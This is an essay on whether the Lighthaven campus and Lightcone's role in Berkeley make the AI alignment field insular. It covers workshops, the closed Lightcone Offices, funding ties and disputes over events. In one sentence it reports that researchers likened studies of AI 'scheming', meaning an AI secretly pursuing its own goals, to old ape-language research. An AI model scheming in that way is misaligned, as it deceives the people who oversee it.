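FAR.AI held its *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* in October 2024 at Chaminade in Santa Cruz rather than at Lighthaven. Its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* had speakers from South Korea's AI safety institute and Tsinghua University in China. Some researchers go to both FAR.AI's workshops and the events at Lighthaven. Jesse Hoogland, who led ILIAD's track on singular learning theory, also spoke in Seoul. Richard Ngo and Jacob Hilton gave talks in Santa Cruz and were on the guest list for ODYSSEY the next year.

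Machine-learning researchers can easily attend a workshop held next to a large conference they were already travelling to, and some of them would never cross an ocean just to talk about alignment. FAR.AI can also go to countries whose researchers rarely come to Berkeley. MATS offers its London office to fellows who cannot get a US visa.

A permanent campus is better suited to long stays. Iliad could follow a five-day conference with a three-week course without changing sites, and organisers who return each year already know how the place works. Participants also have more time to get to know each other than at a one- or two-day workshop.

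No study compares what the two arrangements produce. Counting the papers or collaborations that followed each event would not show whether the venue caused any difference, because FAR.AI mainly invites established machine-learning researchers and ILIAD mainly attracts theorists.

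## The argument that the venue makes the field more insular

Researchers who spend weeks together on one campus have less time for everyone else. Critics already think the alignment field relies too much on its own members, and Lighthaven could add to the problem. But people use the word "insular" for at least four different things, and a campus could make one of them worse while easing another:

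- Researchers' friends, partners, housemates and colleagues all come from the same group.
- Few people outside the field check or criticise its work.
- A small number of people decide who gets money, jobs or a desk.
- Outsiders feel unwelcome, even when nobody has kept them out.

The field could be concentrated in Berkeley without being very insular if researchers there sent all their papers to strangers for review and often hired people they had never met.

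The concentration in Berkeley is also older than the campus. According to The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025), the first international effective altruism summit took place in neighbouring Oakland in 2013. UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI has worked on AI safety since 2016, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Constellation, a nonprofit in downtown Berkeley, is a much larger workplace than Lighthaven. Its *Unsupervised Learning* gives a figure of over 200 individual researchers and organisations. Lighthaven has 10 to 20 long-term residents, so most of the city's alignment researchers would stay where they are if it closed.

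### The argument in four premises

The case against the campus runs as follows:

1. A shared venue draws researchers' contact with each other to one place.
2. Most of the people who come already belong to the same networks.
3. People who keep meeting each other seek less criticism from outside, and take less notice of it.
4. Their research gets worse as a result.

The premise about contact fits people who live at Lighthaven much better than it fits visitors. Someone who attends a five-day ILIAD conference spends a little over 1% of the year there, while MATS fellows stayed for ten weeks. One fellow, Sonia Joseph, an AI researcher at McGill University and Meta who spent the summer of 2024 on the campus, told The New York Times that gatherings like MATS were a more important way into AI safety than academia. If she is right, many newcomers met their first colleagues in the field at Lighthaven.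 But MATS now makes those introductions in its new building.

There is good evidence that people arrive through the same networks, though most of it concerns the whole field. In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed about 350 people, many of whom it thought were doing the most promising work on catastrophic risks, and asked what had influenced them most. According to rounded results reprinted by Lightcone Infrastructure, about 125 people put 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, among their top four influences. About 90 chose university groups and 70 EA conferences, but only 15 chose Lightcone's work other than LessWrong. The survey covered the years before Lighthaven opened, so the field was already recruiting heavily through EA. However, Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite and may have missed people who came by other routes.

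Whether Lighthaven makes the field more insular depends on the event. The blogger nomagicpill recommended LessOnline to people already in "The Scene", meaning the rationalists and the blogs and social media around them. BlueDot, which runs AI safety programmes, brought a more mixed group to the campus for four days in 2026. BlueDot's *Context Week* describes 24 participants, some still exploring the field, debating positions that the organisers assigned. The Progress Conference and The Curve have brought in far more people from outside alignment.

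A visit can also turn an outsider into an insider, which leaves the community with one fewer outside observer. In *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*, Aaronson says he had kept his distance partly because rationalists seemed to be twentysomethings living in group houses, while he was a middle-aged professor with two children. Many of them now have families too, and one of his favourite memories of LessOnline was of toddlers running around Lighthaven.

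### What went wrong at the Lightcone Offices

Lightcone's own staff have made some of the strongest criticisms of putting alignment researchers in one building. They were writing about the Lightcone Offices, which opened in a Berkeley WeWork in August 2021. Three organisations, including FAR.AI, had their main office there, and more than 100 people had roughly permanent access. Lightcone estimates that 500 to 600 people used the space in total, including guests and party attendees.

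The Offices cost about $110,000 a month, of which $70,000 went on rent, $35,000 on food and drink, and $5,000 on contractors. The rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, because the team had started with a flexible arrangement to find out whether anyone wanted an office. Lightcone closed the Offices on 24 March 2023 and published the internal messages in which Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace had explained why in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*.

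Habryka wrote the most relevant message in October 2022, before FTX collapsed. He thought "inner circle dynamics" in the Bay Area had become much worse since Lightcone and Constellation appeared and the community gained money and status. Even he worried about being left out of important gatherings. He had also felt strong social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the Offices. He gave in to that pressure, which he came to think was probably "a terrible mistake".

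Many alignment researchers had told Habryka they found it hard to think clearly in that environment. Some said they had better thoughts after leaving Berkeley or getting some distance from the core of the community. He did not know whether their work had improved.

Pace's message shows how a few people's judgements could decide who got a desk. The team invited people whose work it respected, but also people in good standing in the EA world, such as those with widely read research or major grants from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace wrote that good standing had dominated his choices over the previous 12 months. Funders were therefore indirectly influencing who got into the Offices.

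He was also disappointed that few new projects came out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. He thought most members did little to help each other grow, though he made exceptions for a series of mathematics talks, some exercises run by John Wentworth, and a few teams working on how AI systems acquire values.

These criticisms are credible because Habryka and Pace were describing their own failures, but they are still impressions. Habryka suspected that some of his complaints came from feeling alienated as his community became more professional. Before the closure, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three organisations and 13 other members, and found benefits he had not known about.

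Much of their reasoning had little to do with insularity. FTX's collapse had badly damaged Habryka's trust in EA. He feared that alignment research had sped up investment in AI, and that Anthropic's plan for safety depended on trusting its leaders. Pace found it a burden to look after two sites, and thought an office left little room for experiments once people depended on it.

Some of the complaints are even reasons for more selection. Pace thought EA's grant money had been attracting careerists, and he wanted "a far more discerning boundary" around whatever he built next. That might keep out people chasing grants, but it would also give Lightcone more power over who gets in.

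A commenter later asked why Lightcone had made Lighthaven a priority after deciding that the Offices might be harmful. The reply was that Lighthaven is "both a lot more curated, and a lot less insular". According to the reply, charging for things had made relationships less sycophantic, and big events brought in people from neighbouring communities. Another commenter pointed out that the Offices were for daily co-working, while Lighthaven is mainly a conference venue. Pace had written in 2023 that he would prefer something like an ongoing festival for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. Lighthaven is fairly close to that, so the problems at the Offices are more relevant to its small residential community than to its conferences.

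### Who gets to stay

Lighthaven can be both more curated and less insular because different people choose its visitors and its residents. Outside organisations run almost all the events and decide whom to invite, while Lightcone decides who stays long-term.

Open booking therefore addresses only part of the worry about gatekeeping. A critic of rationalism with enough money could probably hold a conference at Lighthaven, but would have no obvious way to join the residents. Lightcone's opinion of a project also affects the price, which matters to organisers who need a discount.

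The residents are too few to shape a whole field by themselves, but Lightcone also has some influence over grants. Lightcone Infrastructure reports that Habryka is a fund manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, and that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund became a Lightcone programme in 2025. Lightcone also helped SFF build the S-Process, which several funders have used to combine the judgements of many evaluators. It distributed more than $100M in the five years to late 2024. An early-career researcher could depend on the same small circle for a grant, a workplace and a forum to publish on.

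The recusals at SFF are one precaution against favouritism. Habryka has also not felt comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that Lightcone ran. Neither precaution covers the choice of residents. There is no sign that Habryka has used his grantmaking roles to favour people at Lighthaven, but letting outsiders choose some of the residents would do more to address the worry than open booking does.

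### Too little criticism from outside?

The fullest account of insularity in the wider field is Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. It describes researchers who work with, live with and date each other, and are often funded by the same few donors. One example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

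These ties don't show that anyone ignores outside criticism. Better evidence comes from David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish at ordinary machine-learning venues. Common answers were that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

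The lack of contact seems to have done some harm. Researchers who study language processing complained that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do, ignored academic venues and reinvented existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape-language research from about 50 years ago. They worried that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected dangerous AI might read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

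Relying on people they know also saves researchers time, but it puts strangers at a disadvantage. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, said that vetting a stranger takes much more work than taking on someone familiar.

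None of this evidence isolates the effect of Lighthaven. Many of the habits that Transformer describes developed online or at other organisations, and ILIAD has used the campus to build closer links with academia. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, one of the field's largest donors, so even this criticism comes partly from within the network. But it also means the donor is paying for journalism that criticises the field.

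Lightcone is good at getting ideas to a wider public. It built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI that has had more than 9 million views, and Lightcone reports that the US vice president read it. A large audience is different from outside review, though Habryka agrees with critics that the scenario's timelines were too short.

Berkeley's politics may narrow the range of criticism further. Alignment researchers there have few conservative neighbours or colleagues, even though conservatives who distrust concentrated power could be natural allies against dangerous AI. Having Joe Allen at Lighthaven for a weekend during The Curve is a poor substitute for working with people like him all year.

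### Disputes over the campus

Lighthaven can also put people off before they have met anyone there. The New York Times called it a "temple" and the rationalists' de facto headquarters, and compared a weekly reading group there to Bible study. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who has written about technology as a religion, told the paper the movement was not far from being a cult. Joseph, by contrast, said the community attracts outsiders and could be very accepting of, for example, a gay teenager in Kansas.

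Habryka declined the paper's request for a tour, which did little to counter its description of Lighthaven as a gated complex. But journalists can attend events there when the organisers invite them, as they did for The Curve.

Thornton (2026), in *Public hands*, describes an evening at Lighthaven for people who feared that AI would kill them. When the moderator asked sceptics to raise their hands, she and a friend did, and someone told them to follow one of the panellists to a separate room. She took this as a way of getting rid of people who complicated the story. The panellist's presence suggests that the organisers wanted to discuss the sceptics' doubts, but the separate room meant that the rest of the audience did not hear them. Thornton's account is satirical and hostile, so it is better evidence of how the place can feel to an outsider than of what the organisers intended.

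Openness can make people feel unwelcome too. The prediction-market festival Manifest drew complaints in 2024 about some of its speakers. In *my experience at the controversial manifest 2024*, an attendee argued that effective altruists should keep more distance from rationalists and press them not to give a platform to "highly controversial figures". The attendee accepted that Manifest was not an EA event, but thought people would blame EA anyway. Inviting speakers whom others shun widens the range of opinion at a festival, but may drive away guests who find those speakers' views offensive. Lightcone's willingness to rent to almost anyone makes such conflicts hard to avoid.

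In autumn 2026, people on social media were arguing about SlutCon, a Berkeley convention where men practise flirting. Air Mail's *Welcome to SlutCon* (2026) reports that around 100 men, mostly from tech or engineering, had paid between $2,100 and $20,000. Roughly 90 women volunteered or were paid a few hundred dollars to take part. The organisers made attendees take an online quiz on the rules, which barred them from touching the women without asking. Many of the women had attended six hours of training.

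Lightcone's rental policy could allow adult conventions at Lighthaven, which also hosts professional programmes, and some researchers might hesitate to live or work there as a result. Even if one event had clear rules, a resident or visiting student would not know from them what to expect during the rest of the year. An adult convention in Berkeley is not in itself evidence about Lighthaven or alignment research.

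Harassment is a more serious reason for people to stay away from a field. Lorenz (2026), in *Discrimination in AI safety*, writes that she and two colleagues have heard many first-hand accounts of organisations in AI safety and EA mishandling harassment or having no effective way to report it. They are collecting reports from across the field through confidential calls and plan to recommend standards for events and co-working spaces. They also want funders, including SFF, to make minimum standards a condition of their grants. Since SFF funds Lightcone, such a condition could apply to Lighthaven.
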